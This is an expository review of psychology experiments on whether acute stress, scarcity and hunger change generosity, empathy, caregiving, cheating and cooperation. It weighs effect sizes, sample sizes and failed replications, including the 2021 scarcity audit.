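Pooling the studies makes the average much more precise. If all 2,197 people had taken part in one large experiment, the margin of error around −0.06 would be about 0.08 either way. The real margin must be wider, because the studies differed in method and each contributed several related effects. Even so, acute stress is unlikely to raise or lower prosocial behaviour by a medium amount on average across these games.

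Differences between kinds of people or situations are harder to rule out. If half of the pooled participants were men and half women, the margin of error on the difference between the sexes would be about 0.17, twice the margin on the overall average, even under the same ideal assumption. A modest sex difference could therefore have gone undetected. The analysis could also compare only conditions that varied between the available studies. For example, experiments with anonymous strangers cannot show whether stress makes people kinder to friends and meaner to rivals.

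### Who receives the money

One possible reason that stress increased sharing in Zurich but reduced donations in Vinkers's experiment is that another person might become an ally, while Unicef would not. This does not fully explain the conflict, because the Zurich partners were anonymous and could not become allies either, and the men there were also dividing much smaller sums.

Margittai (2015) varied the recipient more directly by asking men to divide money with people at different social distances. Twenty minutes after a stressor, men gave more to people close to them than unstressed men did, but no more to distant people. Men tested 90 minutes after the stressor did not show this increase. The increase in giving to close people supports the clearest prediction of tend-and-befriend, but its timing is the opposite of what Krugers and Joëls propose.

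Steinbeis and colleagues found no such selectivity. Their participants played with members of either their own group or another group. The men treated outsiders worse, returning less to them and spitefully punishing them more, but stress did not change the size of this bias. However, people may not look to members of a laboratory group for support as they would to friends.

The newest of these experiments compares how stressed people treat a potential ally and the source of their stress. Oswald and colleagues put 59 men and 62 women through the group stress test. The participants then played the Zurich games twice, first with other young adults who had not been stressed and then with the committee members who had just silently evaluated them. They shared with peers an average of 2.83 times out of four, and with committee members 2.27 times. They also trusted peers more (2.52 against 2.02),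 were more trustworthy towards them (3.06 against 2.40), and punished them slightly less.

Oswald and colleagues interpret this as participants befriending peers and fighting back against judges. But every participant went through the stress test, so we can't tell how much of the gap stress caused. Even unstressed students might give more money to another student than to a member of the research staff. Participants who reacted more strongly to the test did not distinguish more sharply between peers and judges, which gives some reason to doubt that stress was responsible. Participants also always played with peers first, so some may have given judges less because they felt they had already given enough. The next step is to add an unstressed group and a friendly committee, as Oswald and colleagues propose.

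### Existing dispositions

Another explanation for the mixed results is that stress amplifies people's existing tendencies. Stress seems to make people deliberate less and rely more on their first impulse. If a generous person's first impulse is to share and a selfish person's is to keep the money, stress should push them in opposite directions, and average giving might not change at all.

*Empathy Modulates the Effect of Stress Reactivity on Generous Giving* (Azulay, Guy and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 123 students in Jerusalem. About three days before the experiment, the students filled in a questionnaire on trait empathy. In the laboratory, they went through the Trier test or a control version without an audience. Each student then received an envelope and a box with ten one-shekel coins, worth about $3 in total. The experimenter left the room, and the student kept some coins and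 sealed the rest in the envelope for another student.

Stress on its own had no significant effect on the number of coins in the envelope (p = 0.26). A larger rise in cortisol went with giving more among students high in empathy and giving less among students low in empathy. The amplification theory predicts this pattern, and the team had predicted it in advance.

I would be a weak basis for a general theory, however, for two reasons.

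The experimenters assigned the stress test at random but could not assign the cortisol response, so students whose cortisol rose sharply may have differed from the others in ways that also affect giving. The sample was also small for a three-way comparison. The team had calculated that it needed 128 people just to detect medium-sized effects of stress and sex, and the pandemic stopped recruitment before it could add more. The pattern was stronger in women, but only 28 women took the stress test.

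*Opposing Roles of Testosterone and Cortisol in Prosocial Risk-Taking* (Huang, Zhang and Zhuang, 2026) reports that Schulreich and colleagues (2022) found that rises in cortisol after acute stress reduced charitable donations among people who were good at mentalising, a form of cognitive empathy. Weaker value signals in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, statistically accounted for the drop. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that stress simply amplifies existing dispositions, which would predict larger donations from these people if skill at understanding others were a generous disposition.

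Both results could hold if some people give because they feel for others, some give because they think through what a donation would do, and stress disrupts only the thinking. The donation result concerns mentalising alone, whereas Azulay's questionnaire combined sympathy, perspective-taking, personal distress and identification with fictional characters in one score. If this explanation is right, stress should increase giving among people high in sympathy and reduce it among those who rely on perspective-taking. But the two experiments also differed in the recipient (a student or a charity), so the contrast may have nothing to do with kinds of empathy.

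Huang and colleagues' own data also link higher cortisol to less generosity, though their study used no stressor. They measured resting cortisol in 69 men who could accept or skip each of a series of gambles. The men always paid for losses themselves, but in half of the gambles any winnings went to a charity. Men with higher cortisol gambled less, especially for the charity. Fear of losing could explain this just as well as a lack of concern for others could, because a man who gambles for charity has no winnings of his own to offset his losses.

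Other evidence on amplification is mixed. *Acute stress reduces effortful prosocial behaviour* cites a finding that stress accentuates existing differences in dishonesty. In the burnout study, cynical participants were less prosocial, but stress did not significantly widen the gap between them and the rest. If stress amplifies existing differences, gifts should also vary more under stress. In *Social Value Orientation Moderated the Effect of Acute Stress*, gifts varied slightly less under stress, with a standard deviation of 16.8 tokens compared with 18.6 in the control group. With about 80 participants in total, this is only weak evidence against amplification, but other researchers could repeat the comparison with data they already have.

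A better test would measure each person's giving on a calm day and again under stress, with a control group that plays twice without stress. If stress amplifies people's existing tendencies, those who gave a lot at first should give even more under stress, and those who gave little should give even less. The control group is necessary because people who give unusually much or little one time tend to give closer to the average the next time, even without stress.

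### Men and women

The evidence for a sex difference is weak. Men in Zurich and women in Germany both shared more under stress, and Nitschke and colleagues found no sex difference in the effect of stress across their studies. Experiments that include both sexes are more informative because everyone faces the same procedure. In Azulay's experiment, stress affected men's and women's giving about equally, even though men's cortisol rose more. In Oswald's experiment, men and women favoured peers over judges to a similar extent.

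Azulay, however, found that empathy made more difference to stressed women than to stressed men, and in a 2017 experiment by Nickels and colleagues, most results on punishment, cooperation and taking risks for others supported different responses in men and women. Overall, the experiments do not support the original claim that women befriend under stress while men fight or flee, though a small difference, or one that appears only in certain situations, remains possible.

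### Punishing unfair offers

If stress makes people more aggressive, it might also make them punish unfairness more. Vinkers and colleagues expected more punishment immediately after the stressor and less later, as self-control recovered. Each man in their experiment received 20 offers, supposedly from earlier participants, of 10 to 50 per cent of a sum of up to €25. Seventy-five minutes after the stressor, stressed men rejected fewer offers of 30 per cent, which are neither clearly fair nor clearly insulting.

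Vinkers and colleagues suggest that self-control helped these men take the money rather than act on their annoyance. But they also mention the opposite theory, that refusing money to defend a norm takes self-control, in which case the same result would mean that the men had less of it. The number of rejected offers isn't enough to tell which theory is right.

Other studies also show little sign of increased aggression. Steinbeis and colleagues found that stressed men used costly punishment less, and the Zurich games showed no change in either sex. *Sex differences in the effects of acute stress on behavior* (Youssef, Bachew and colleagues, 2018) found that stressed women rejected fewer offers, whether or not the offers were fair. The women seem to have been more reluctant to refuse offers in general, rather than more tolerant of unfair ones.

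People who see someone else treated unfairly may respond differently from the victim. The token experiment on social value orientation included a third-party punishment task, in which an observer who has lost nothing can pay to intervene. Stressed observers committed about 8 tokens on average, compared with 5 in the control group, although they did not intervene more often. Self-interest could explain why a victim accepts a bad offer, since the victim keeps some money, but not why an observer intervenes, since the observer only loses money. This is a single result from a small sample and needs repeating.

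Rejecting fewer offers is also hard to classify as more or less prosocial. Someone who accepts a bad offer leaves the proposer better off, but may encourage him to make the same offer to the next person.

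## Stress experiments on empathy, effort and care

Nitschke and colleagues found that acute stress hardly changes how much people give in money games on average. It could still change how people feel about others and treat them outside such games, so other experimenters have measured how stressed people react to others' pain, how hard they will work for a stranger, and how well they look after an infant.

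### Reactions to another person's pain

Several experiments reviewed by Heyers and colleagues suggest that stress increases affective empathy. Gonzalez-Liencres and colleagues (2016) found that stressed participants rated another person's pain as more unpleasant than unstressed participants did. Tomova and colleagues (2017) found stronger brain responses to others' pain in stressed men. In another experiment, participants saw pictures of more complex emotions, such as frustration or jubilation. Stressed participants shared these emotions more but were no better at identifying them.

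Cortisol may be part of the cause. *The Hypothalamus-Pituitary-Adrenal Axis and Social Cognition in Borderline Personality Disorder*, a review that also covers healthy people, reports that self-rated emotional empathy rises both after a social stressor and after stimulation of the mineralocorticoid receptor, one of the two receptors cortisol acts on. Researchers can stimulate the receptor with a drug, without putting participants in front of a hostile committee that might leave them wanting comfort.

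Tomova and colleagues proposed in their paper's title that the stronger brain responses "might explain how acute stress increases prosociality". This is uncertain, because men who respond strongly to others' pain may be more generous with or without stress. Stress also does not reliably increase giving across the money games, so there may be little effect to explain.

Other experiments found that stress weakens affective empathy. Spencer, Bos and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Stress*, cite findings that it can reduce both emotional contagion (catching another person's mood) and responses to others' pain. They also cite evidence that stressed people smile less at pleasant pictures. Because stress directs attention towards possible threats, a stressed viewer might react more to a wound and less to a birthday party. This could explain the reduced smiling, but not the weaker responses to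 pain.

Jonas Nitschke and Bartz (2023) reviewed this literature systematically in *The association between acute stress & empathy*. They found abundant evidence that stress is contagious, meaning that calm people become stressed when they watch someone under stress. Fewer studies had stressed the observers themselves, and their results were mixed, with some evidence that stress blocks the contagion of other people's emotions. Nitschke and Bartz conclude that the effect of stress on empathy depends on context. That seems right, but there isn't yet enough evidence to predict when stress will increase affective empathy and when it will reduce it.

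### Distress and concern

Even if stress makes other people's pain more unpleasant to watch, it may not make anyone more concerned about them. Psychologists divide affective empathy into personal distress, which is discomfort at another's suffering, and empathic concern, which is compassion for the sufferer. People can relieve their personal distress by looking away, without helping the sufferer.

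Personal distress and empathic concern seem to have partly different bases in the brain. *Neurological mechanisms of empathy for distress* summarises research by Arioli and colleagues in which people's tendency to feel personal distress was related to the volume of grey matter in the insula and the amygdala. Empathic concern was related to other regions, including the medial precuneus, towards the back of the brain. Researchers also use responses in the insula, among other regions, as a sign of empathy for pain, so a stronger response there could mean more distress, more concern or both.

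Ratings of unpleasantness have a similar problem. They measure how the viewer feels, and someone who has just been through a mock interview may find any unpleasant picture harder to bear. Comparing them with ratings of neutral pictures doesn't rule this out. A better comparison would include unpleasant pictures in which nobody suffers, such as rotting food.

Viewers may also imagine the injury happening to themselves. In *Acute psychosocial stress and emotion regulation skills modulate empathic reactions to pain*, participants saw photographs of hands and feet in painful situations and were told to judge the pain from the other person's perspective. In the earlier work by Jackson and colleagues that the study drew on, people rated pain lower and took longer to respond when they took the other person's perspective than when they took their own. If stress makes people fall back on whatever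 takes the least thought, they may switch to their own perspective, which would raise their ratings without any increase in concern for the other person.

Researchers could separate distress from concern by varying how easily a participant can leave. Suppose stressed participants watch a woman receive painful shocks and may take some of them in her place. If they want to end their own discomfort, they should help when they have to keep watching but leave when leaving is easy. Participants who are concerned about her should help in both cases, because leaving wouldn't spare her any shocks. Researchers can't tell these motives apart with a money game played after the pictures.

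### Working out what others feel

The evidence on cognitive empathy is also mixed, and the type of test seems to matter. Nitschke and Bartz found that most studies of simple emotion recognition, such as naming the emotion in a face, show no conclusive effect of stress. One exception is an experiment by Deckers and Lobbestael, cited in the review of borderline personality disorder, in which people recognised emotions better after the Trier test.

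In more complex tasks, stress may affect men and women differently. In *Stress and Stress-Induced Glucocorticoids Facilitate Empathic Accuracy in Men*, Nitschke, Pruessner and Bartz studied how accurately people judge what someone else is feeling. Stress made men more accurate and had no effect on women. The researchers had expected stress to help, because it shifts the brain's resources from deliberate control towards noticing what is important. They also had reason to expect a sex difference, since men's cortisol usually rises more under stress.

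Spencer and colleagues cite a study of romantic couples by Crenshaw and colleagues in which stress made women worse at such judgements and had little effect on men. The findings of the two studies differ on whether stress helps or harms, but in both, stress improved men's judgements relative to women's. The original version of tend-and-befriend suggests the reverse, because a woman looking for allies needs to know who is friendly. But a frightened man also has good reason to work out whether the people around him are angry.

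### Squeezing for Thomas

The handgrip experiment avoids some of these problems because it measures what people do for someone else. Paul Forbes and colleagues tested male students in Vienna for *Acute stress reduces effortful prosocial behaviour*. They analysed the choices of 47 stressed men and 46 controls. One man in each group gave too little saliva for the cortisol analysis.

In the scanner, each man made 150 choices between resting and squeezing, half for himself and half for Thomas, the stranger. The choices came in six runs of 25, and before every run the stressed men did mental arithmetic or counted backwards while the experimenters hurried them. During the arithmetic, they could see a video of the experimenters watching them and a score that seemed below average. The controls did similar sums without time pressure or an audience. Repeating the stressful tasks kept the stressed group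 under stress throughout the session, so the experiment can't separate the early phase of the stress response from the late one.

Stressed men chose to work for themselves more often than for Thomas at every level of effort. Control men did so only at the higher levels, and worked about as readily for Thomas as for themselves at the two lowest, 30 and 40 per cent of maximum force. The groups therefore differed only at low effort, and when Forbes and colleagues tested each level separately, the difference was significant only at 40 per cent.

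Once they had chosen to work, the stressed men squeezed as hard as the controls and succeeded almost as often (97.7 per cent of the time, compared with 98.7). They found the squeezing more physically demanding by the end, but the men whose ratings rose most were no less likely to choose to work, so simple fatigue is an unlikely explanation.

Forbes and colleagues suggest that the groups looked alike at high effort because stress had also made the men less willing to work hard for anyone, including themselves. Helping a stranger at 70 per cent of maximum force may also be so unappealing that even calm men favour themselves. Either way, stress should make the most difference to small favours that people usually do without much thought.

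The results fit the self-focus theory, but the important comparison is between stressed and control men in the gap between their choices for themselves and for Thomas. Stress may have widened that gap by making men work less for Thomas, or by making them keener to earn money for themselves. The second possibility would be a change in reward sensitivity, with no loss of concern for Thomas. Comparing the two groups' choices for Thomas directly, and then their choices for themselves, would separate the two possibilities.

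### How much weight the interaction can bear

The main result is that the effect of stress on the gap between self and Thomas depended on the level of effort. This three-way interaction was statistically strong (p < 0.001), but there are three reasons for caution.

First, the sample may have been too small. Forbes and colleagues had calculated that they needed 90 men to detect a simpler effect, a wider gap under stress across all levels of effort. A pattern that changes from one level to the next is harder to estimate, because each level supplies only a fifth of the choices. A reviewer asked how readers could trust such results when the study had not been designed to detect them, and the researchers agreed that studies with larger samples should try to replicate them.

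They had also predicted that stress would reduce effort for Thomas compared with effort for oneself, but they had not predicted that this would happen at 40 per cent of maximum force. A result at one level out of five is less convincing when nobody named the level beforehand, although it helps that they corrected for the number of comparisons. They also found a difference when they combined the two lowest levels (p = 0.035), but that analysis was exploratory.

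The last reason is that the statistical model was simplified. Men differ in how much they mind effort, and a full model would estimate that sensitivity separately for each man. Such models did not work properly with these data, so the researchers used one that allowed men to differ in their overall willingness to work and in the gap between working for themselves and for Thomas, but not in their sensitivity to effort. In a model simplified this way, a few men with unusual reactions to effort can look like a difference between the groups, and the pattern can seem more certain than it is. The tiny p-value is therefore probably too low.

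Forbes and colleagues expected stress to change the behaviour of the more selfish men most. Before the experiment, the men completed a measure of social value orientation, which is how a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and someone else. The effect of being in the stress group did not depend significantly on the men's orientation (p = 0.37).

They then pooled the stressed men and the controls, and replaced group membership with how stressed each man said he felt over the whole session. This time, stress interacted with how prosocial the men were (p = 0.02). Among relatively selfish men, the share of effortful choices made for Thomas fell by about 3 percentage points for each standard deviation of felt stress. Among relatively prosocial men, it did not change significantly. When they used cortisol instead of felt stress in a third analysis, there was again no interaction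 (p = 0.46).

This analysis relies on how stressed the men said they felt, which was not randomly assigned. Those who reported high stress may have been anxious by temperament or disliked being in a scanner. The researchers had a good reason to look at felt stress, because some men in the stress group hardly responded and some controls were stressed anyway. But with three independent tests, there is about a 14 per cent chance that at least one p-value will fall below 0.05 by luck. Azulay and colleagues also found that stress reactions went with less giving among less caring people, but in their experiment the pattern appeared with cortisol. If stress does amplify selfishness, it is not clear which part of the stress response is responsible.

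The brain scans showed the same pattern. In the stress group as a whole, there was no difference in the response of the anterior insula or the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, two regions that respond to effort and reward. Among men who felt more stressed, activity in the cingulate tracked the value of Thomas's rewards less closely, with no difference for their own rewards. This suggests that stress made them care less about Thomas rather than more about themselves, but only if felt stress caused the difference.

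The experiment gives moderate evidence that stress makes young men put themselves ahead of a stranger when helping would take little effort, but only weak evidence that it affects selfish men the most.

### Stressed mothers and their infants

Tend-and-befriend makes no clear prediction about a stranger like Thomas. Its most direct test is to stress a mother and then watch her with her baby.

Bruinhof, Beijers and colleagues (2025), in *Mother–infant stress contagion?*, studied 91 Dutch mothers whose babies were about eight weeks old. While a babysitter looked after the baby in another room, 47 of the mothers took the Trier stress test in front of judges who appeared on a television screen. The other 44 rated how soft and pleasant various fabrics felt. Each mother then rejoined her baby and spent 13 minutes undressing, weighing and dressing it. Observers who did not know which task she had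 done watched videos of this and scored her sensitivity (responding promptly and suitably to the baby's signals), cooperation (not interfering with what the baby was doing), and warmth and hostility towards the baby.

The test stressed the mothers, raising their cortisol and negative mood, but it had no significant effect on their care. On a nine-point scale, stressed mothers averaged 5.55 for sensitivity and the others 5.91. That is a standardised difference of about −0.17, with a margin of error of roughly 0.4 either way. The result is compatible with a moderate decline in sensitivity but with at most a small improvement, which counts against the idea that stress makes mothers noticeably more attentive. The scores were in the middle of the scale, so the mothers had plenty of room to improve.

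An earlier trial by Tronick and colleagues, which exposed both mother and infant to a stressor, also found no difference in the quality of care, but stressed mothers vocalised more often and in a flatter tone. Bruinhof and colleagues suggest that stress may affect details such as voice, touch or gaze without changing an overall score. They also note that the quality of a mother's care is fairly stable over time, so 20 minutes of stress would not easily change it.

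Some experiments have found more of an effect. Spencer and colleagues cite two. In one, by Doan and colleagues, stress led mothers to feed their children in less helpful ways. The other, by Probst and colleagues, linked stress to a stronger motivation to care for infants. Both results could be right, since a mother may want to look after her child more but do it less well. Feeding a reluctant child takes patience, which stress might reduce even if her affection stays the same.

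The trials are a limited test of tend-and-befriend, because the theory is about threats such as predators, which endanger the infant as well as the mother. A panel of judges threatens only the mother's pride. Before each stressed mother saw her baby again, Bruinhof and colleagues also told her that she had done well, so she had nothing to protect the baby from. A fairer test would use a mild threat to both, such as a sudden loud noise, and record whether the mother moves closer to the baby or picks it up.

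### Childless women and a crying doll

Spencer and colleagues measured empathy and care in the same people, so their study can be used to examine whether a change in one leads to a change in the other. They recruited 130 childless women aged 18 to 25. Sixty-three took an adapted Trier test, and 67 had a friendly chat about holidays and played a game. The team interrupted both procedures twice, first for two empathy tasks and then for ten minutes with a lifelike baby doll.

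In the first empathy task, the women looked at photographs of children in happy, neutral or distressing scenes and rated their own compassion and positive feelings. Electrodes on their faces recorded smiling and frowning, which measured affective empathy without relying on self-report. In the second task, a test of cognitive empathy, the women saw only the eyes of various faces and chose which of four words described what each person was thinking or feeling.

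The women then had to care for the doll as if it were their own child. It lay quiet for about three minutes, cried for five minutes whatever they did, and fell quiet again. They had a bottle, a blanket, toys and a computer on which they could check their email. The stressed women believed they would have to go back to the maths problem afterwards and present a case study to the committee, so their stress was not yet over.

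Spencer and colleagues had expected stress to reduce sensitivity, but the two groups' scores differed by only 0.03 on a nine-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.6 of a point either way. The result also fits poorly with *Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations*, since a crying baby seems as immediate a need as an experimenter could arrange. However, five minutes of inconsolable crying is itself stressful. If it also stressed the control group, the experiment compared very stressed women with moderately stressed ones.

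Stress had no reliable effect on empathy either. The stressed women's facial responses differed somewhat less between happy and distressing photographs, which would suggest weaker affective empathy, but the effect was not significant once the team corrected for the number of tests. Stress did not reliably change their compassion ratings or how well they read people's eyes. The women did the empathy tasks only 5 to 15 minutes after the stressor began, whereas most researchers wait 20 to 25 minutes, so an effect that depends on the cortisol peak may not have appeared yet.

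None of the empathy tasks predicted how well a woman cared for the doll. Women who scored higher on a questionnaire about empathic concern, which asked about tender feelings for people less fortunate than oneself, did care for it somewhat better (a correlation of 0.28). The tasks may have failed to predict care partly because the team reduced rapid changes in each woman's facial muscles to a single number, which loses a good deal of information. But the result also suggests that experimenters who find a change in people's momentary reactions to suffering should not assume that their care will change too.

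## Experiments on scarcity and hunger

Participants in the stress experiments feared being judged badly, but they were not short of anything. Other experimenters have tried to make people short of something, or at least feel that they are, before measuring whether they share, cooperate or cheat. How much we can learn from these experiments about real scarcity depends heavily on how the experimenters produced the shortage.

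### Ways of inducing scarcity

The cheapest method is to remind participants of scarcity. They recall times when they did not have enough, or imagine living that way, while a control group thinks about something neutral. The reminder changes what participants think about but not what they own. It may also lower their mood or lead them to guess what the experimenter hopes to find.

Other experimenters give some participants less money. These participants really are poorer during the game, but their choices are harder to interpret because each euro they spend on someone else is a larger share of what they have. In *When resources run short*, for example, people with little money did less to punish unfairness towards others. The researchers acknowledge that this may partly be an ordinary income effect, since people with less money spend less on most things. Experimenters can avoid this problem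 by creating scarcity in one task and then giving everyone the same sum for the next.

Fasting makes a student physically hungry but leaves her with as much money as before, so it matters whether the experimenter then asks her to share food or money. She also knows that she can eat when the session ends, unlike someone who can't afford food.

### Reminders and self-interest

Roux, Goldsmith and Bonezzi proposed in 2015 that thinking about scarcity makes people more competitive, meaning more focused on their own welfare. If so, people who think about scarcity should keep their money when giving doesn't benefit them and give more when it does.

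In one study, undergraduates recalled either recent experiences of scarcity or what they had done in the past week. They could then anonymously donate $1 of the $6 they had earned to charity. Students who had recalled scarcity were more likely to keep the dollar. They also scored higher on a competitiveness questionnaire, and these scores statistically accounted for the drop in donations. However, the students filled in the questionnaire after deciding whether to donate. Those who kept the dollar may have described themselves as competitive to explain their choice, so the choice could have caused the competitive answers.

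Another study tested whether scarcity can increase generosity. Some participants listed things they could not do if resources such as water and petrol were unavailable, while others listed things they could do if the resources were available. They all then imagined that an acquaintance had helped them with a difficult assignment, and said whether they would buy a thank-you gift and how much they would spend. Participants who had thought about scarcity were keener to give and willing to spend more when the scenario presented the gift as a way to secure more help later. Scarcity made no difference when the gift brought them no benefit.

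Roux suggests that the norm of returning favours may explain the lack of difference. That is plausible, but competitiveness alone should have led to a smaller gift, because a gift with no return is a pure loss. Nobody in this study bought anything either, so the evidence for greater generosity is about what people say they would do.

### The 2021 audit

These studies rely on the assumption that a few minutes of remembering or imagining can create a scarcity mindset. In *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*, O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021) repeated 20 published scarcity studies, many of which relied on the same assumption.

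The team started with 198 articles that cited a 2012 paper by Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir, which had inspired much of this research. An article qualified if it contained a study that included scarcity in its design and could run online. Two reviewers agreed that 23 articles qualified, and 32 qualified according to at least one of them. The team drew articles from this set at random, and if an article contained several suitable studies, it picked one at random. It registered its methods and analyses in advance and used 2.5 times as many participants as the original studies.

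All 20 original results were statistically significant, but only four of the new ones were. The effect was smaller than the original in 16 cases, and in six it ran in the opposite direction. If none of the 20 effects were real, about one new result would still have been significant by chance, so four is only slightly more than chance would produce. These are the counts as first published, and the team later corrected the main figure and parts of the text.

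O'Donnell and colleagues also used the larger samples to estimate how likely each original study was to detect the effect it reported. For 11 of the 20 studies, the upper end of the estimated range was below 33 per cent. Most of the original studies, like the stress experiments with money games, were therefore far too small to reliably detect the effects they were looking for.

Three of the four successes made people think about tight finances and then had them make a financial or consumer decision, such as whether to buy a lasting object or an experience. The fourth linked economic insecurity to physical pain.

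The audit failed to replicate one of the best-known findings in the field, which Collins (2022) discusses in *Replicating scarcity*. In the original research, shoppers at a New Jersey mall imagined a car repair and then took a reasoning test. When the repair cost $3,000 rather than $300, poorer shoppers did worse, by the equivalent of 13 or 14 IQ points, while richer shoppers did about equally well at either price. The audit repeated one version of this experiment and found no significant effect.

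A letter in the same journal, *A scarcity literature mischaracterized with an empirical audit* (2023), objected to the audit's description of the field. The original research team had also repeated all of the 2012 paper's studies with larger samples and found some results more robust than others.

The audit's scope is open to dispute because it covered only studies that could run online, where effects may be smaller. O'Donnell and colleagues also point out that some of the largest reported effects come from hard-to-reach communities, which an online study can't easily test. An imagined repair bill may worry someone who is behind on the rent much more than a typical online participant. The audit is strong evidence that brief online manipulations of scarcity are unreliable, but it provides little evidence about what poverty does to people.

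### Claims about helping that rest on reminders

One of the 20 studies came from the paper by Roux, Goldsmith and Bonezzi. *On the Psychology of Scarcity*, an entry in the online atlas of replications kept by the open-science group FORRT, reports that the scarcity manipulation had no overall effect among more than 400 participants (p = 0.90), while people's social value orientation had a strong effect. The entry classifies the result as mixed.

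An overall effect of zero is consistent with a theory in which scarcity makes people selfish in some situations and generous in others. But researchers still need to replicate that contrast, ideally by comparing real gifts that benefit the giver with real gifts that don't. Until they do, the claim that thinking about scarcity makes people serve their own interests is plausible but poorly supported.

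A related finding, that advertisements for goods in limited supply make people more aggressive, held up less well when the study was repeated. FORRT's *The Dark Side of Scarcity Promotions* reports that participants in the new version scored almost the same whether or not they had seen such an advertisement (0.33 and 0.32).

The failed car-repair study is relevant to helping, although it didn't test it. Many accounts of scarcity and helping, including the 2024 framework, rely on the idea that worry uses up mental capacity. If an imagined bill doesn't reliably impair reasoning, experimenters can't assume that it changes giving by using up mental capacity.

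Experiments on fasting or actual losses of money do not depend on reminders, so these failures are weaker evidence against them. Reminders of tight finances may still affect donations, because a donation is a money decision and most of the audit's four successes concerned money decisions, although none of the four measured helping.

### Hunger and thirst

*Acute hunger does not always undermine prosociality* (Häusser et al., 2019) compared hungry and fed people in a range of tasks, including the dictator game and public goods games. Some tasks used money and others used food. Hunger had no significant effect on sharing or cooperation in the individual studies, and the average effects were around a tenth of a standard deviation or less. People asked to predict the results expected hunger to make others considerably more selfish.

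The result for food is more surprising, because food is worth more to a hungry person. The stake theory therefore predicts that hungry people will share less of it, unless the recipient is hungry too. One explanation is that a healthy adult who has gone a few hours without food is still far from the survival threshold at which herders stop giving. The experiments therefore suggest that missing a meal hardly changes generosity, but they don't show how people behave in a famine.

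Hunger may have a clearer effect on honesty. *Material Scarcity and Unethical Economic Behavior* (Elbæk, Mitkidis and colleagues, 2021) describes five laboratory experiments by Yam and colleagues. Hungry or thirsty people were more willing than others to behave unethically if it could relieve their hunger or thirst, but less willing to do so for unrelated goods. In a study by Williams and colleagues, people deprived of food or water cheated more to win a prize, but only if the prize was something they lacked.

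This selectivity is hard to explain if hunger simply makes people selfish or weakens their self-control, because either should increase cheating for any attractive prize. It fits the idea that people focus on what they lack. However, Elbæk and colleagues note that Briers and colleagues (2006) found that physical need affected prosocial behaviour in a different domain. Hunger might therefore make people give less money even though it does not make them cheat more for money, but Häusser's results make a large effect on giving unlikely.

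### Cheating when short of money

Elbæk and colleagues combined 44 published and unpublished studies, with 6,921 participants, on scarcity and unethical economic behaviour, by which they mean gaining something immorally, such as by cheating for money. They divided scarcity into four types and calculated a standardised difference for each.

| Type of scarcity | Increase in unethical behaviour |
|---|---|
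| Hunger, thirst and other physical deprivation | 0.39 |
| Reminders of scarcity | 0.32 |
| Lack of money | 0.24 |
| Lower social class | 0.02 |

The researchers conclude that acute scarcity makes people cheat more and that chronic scarcity does not. These studies therefore give no reason to expect poor people to be less honest than rich people. The contrast between acute and chronic scarcity is less secure, because experimenters can assign hunger or a small payment at random, but not social class. Class may be correlated with other things that affect honesty, and these could hide an effect of chronic scarcity.

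The figure of 0.32 for reminders is also hard to reconcile with the audit, in which most effects shrank and many disappeared. Elbæk and colleagues tested for publication bias and found their results robust to it. But O'Donnell and colleagues warn that a meta-analysis can make selectively reported findings look solid. If researchers try several analyses and report only the one that worked, their results are exaggerated, and pooling the studies doesn't correct this. New studies registered in advance are more trustworthy here, so 0.32 is probably too high.

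Some experiments on lack of money may have measured resentment instead. Gino and Pierce found that participants cheated more when they were given less money than their partners, partly out of envy. A participant who gets €5 while his partner gets €20 has been treated unfairly, which might make him cheat even if €5 were plenty. Sharma and colleagues found that financially deprived people cheated more and judged cheating less harshly, but the effect disappeared when they knew that cheating could not relieve their deprivation. As with hunger, people seem to have cheated to get what they lacked.

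People can cheat more without caring less about others. A father who steals bread for his children is acting both dishonestly and prosocially. Elbæk and colleagues cite work by Dubois and colleagues in which lower-class people were more likely to behave unethically only when it could benefit their own group. In most laboratory tasks, cheaters take money from an experimenter's research budget, which people may not see as harming anyone. The meta-analysis is therefore better evidence about rule-breaking than about generosity.

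### Responses to other people's pain

Scarcity could make people help less by briefly weakening their empathy. Li, Meng and Cui (2023) studied how a scarcity mindset affects reactions to people in pain. According to Civai and colleagues, scarcity makes people judge others' pain as less intense.

This would differ from the effect of acute stress in some of the experiments described earlier, where stressed people found others' pain more unpleasant to watch. However, ratings of how much an injury hurts someone else mainly reflect cognitive rather than affective empathy. Someone preoccupied with her own shortage may pay less attention to a picture and rate the pain lower without caring less about the person in it.

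Experiments also need to test whether reduced empathy leads people to help less. An experimenter would have to induce scarcity, measure participants' responses to another person's pain, and then let them help that person. If scarcity reduces helping by reducing empathy, help should fall most among participants whose responses to pain fall most. This result would still be incomplete evidence, since inattentive participants might score low on both measures.

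People's general capacity for empathy seems to offer some protection against the effects of scarcity. Civai and colleagues cite research in which people under scarcity shared more if they reported higher cognitive empathy. Scarcity also reduced activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region in the middle of the front of the brain, but less so in these people. Scarcity doesn't always make people less compassionate. When people believe that vaccines are in short supply, they are less inclined to get vaccinated themselves, which Civai and colleagues attribute to compassion for those who need the vaccine more.

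### Following the group

*Scarcity and Cooperation* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the effect of scarcity depends on how cooperative other people are. Chinese students estimated the number of dots on a screen and won or lost tokens. They started with one token in the scarcity condition and ten in the abundance condition, and stayed near their starting number. Everyone needed at least one token at the end of a block to earn a 5-yuan reward, so students in the scarcity condition were always close to missing out.

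Between rounds of the dot task, the students played a public goods game with three other players. Each had 8 yuan and could contribute all of it or nothing. The experimenters doubled the contributions and divided them equally among the four, so a student who contributed got back 4 yuan of their own money. About 70 per cent of the other players contributed in one block and about 30 per cent in the other. Both groups of students had the same sum to contribute, so an income effect can't explain a difference between them.

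When most others cooperated, students in the scarcity condition contributed 58 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent in the abundance condition. When few others cooperated, both groups contributed about 22 per cent of the time. A second experiment, in which students could contribute any amount up to 8 yuan, showed the same pattern. With generous partners, students contributed an average of 4.69 yuan in the scarcity condition and 2.40 in the abundance condition. With stingy partners, the averages were 2.01 and 1.76.

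Luo and colleagues conclude that scarcity makes people follow cooperative norms more closely. Scarcity did not change the students' estimates of how often others contributed, so they seem to have responded differently to the same information. Reciprocity is a less likely explanation, because the students knew they would never meet the same players twice. The experiments could hardly have detected whether scarcity might also draw people towards an uncooperative norm, because both groups were already close to it.

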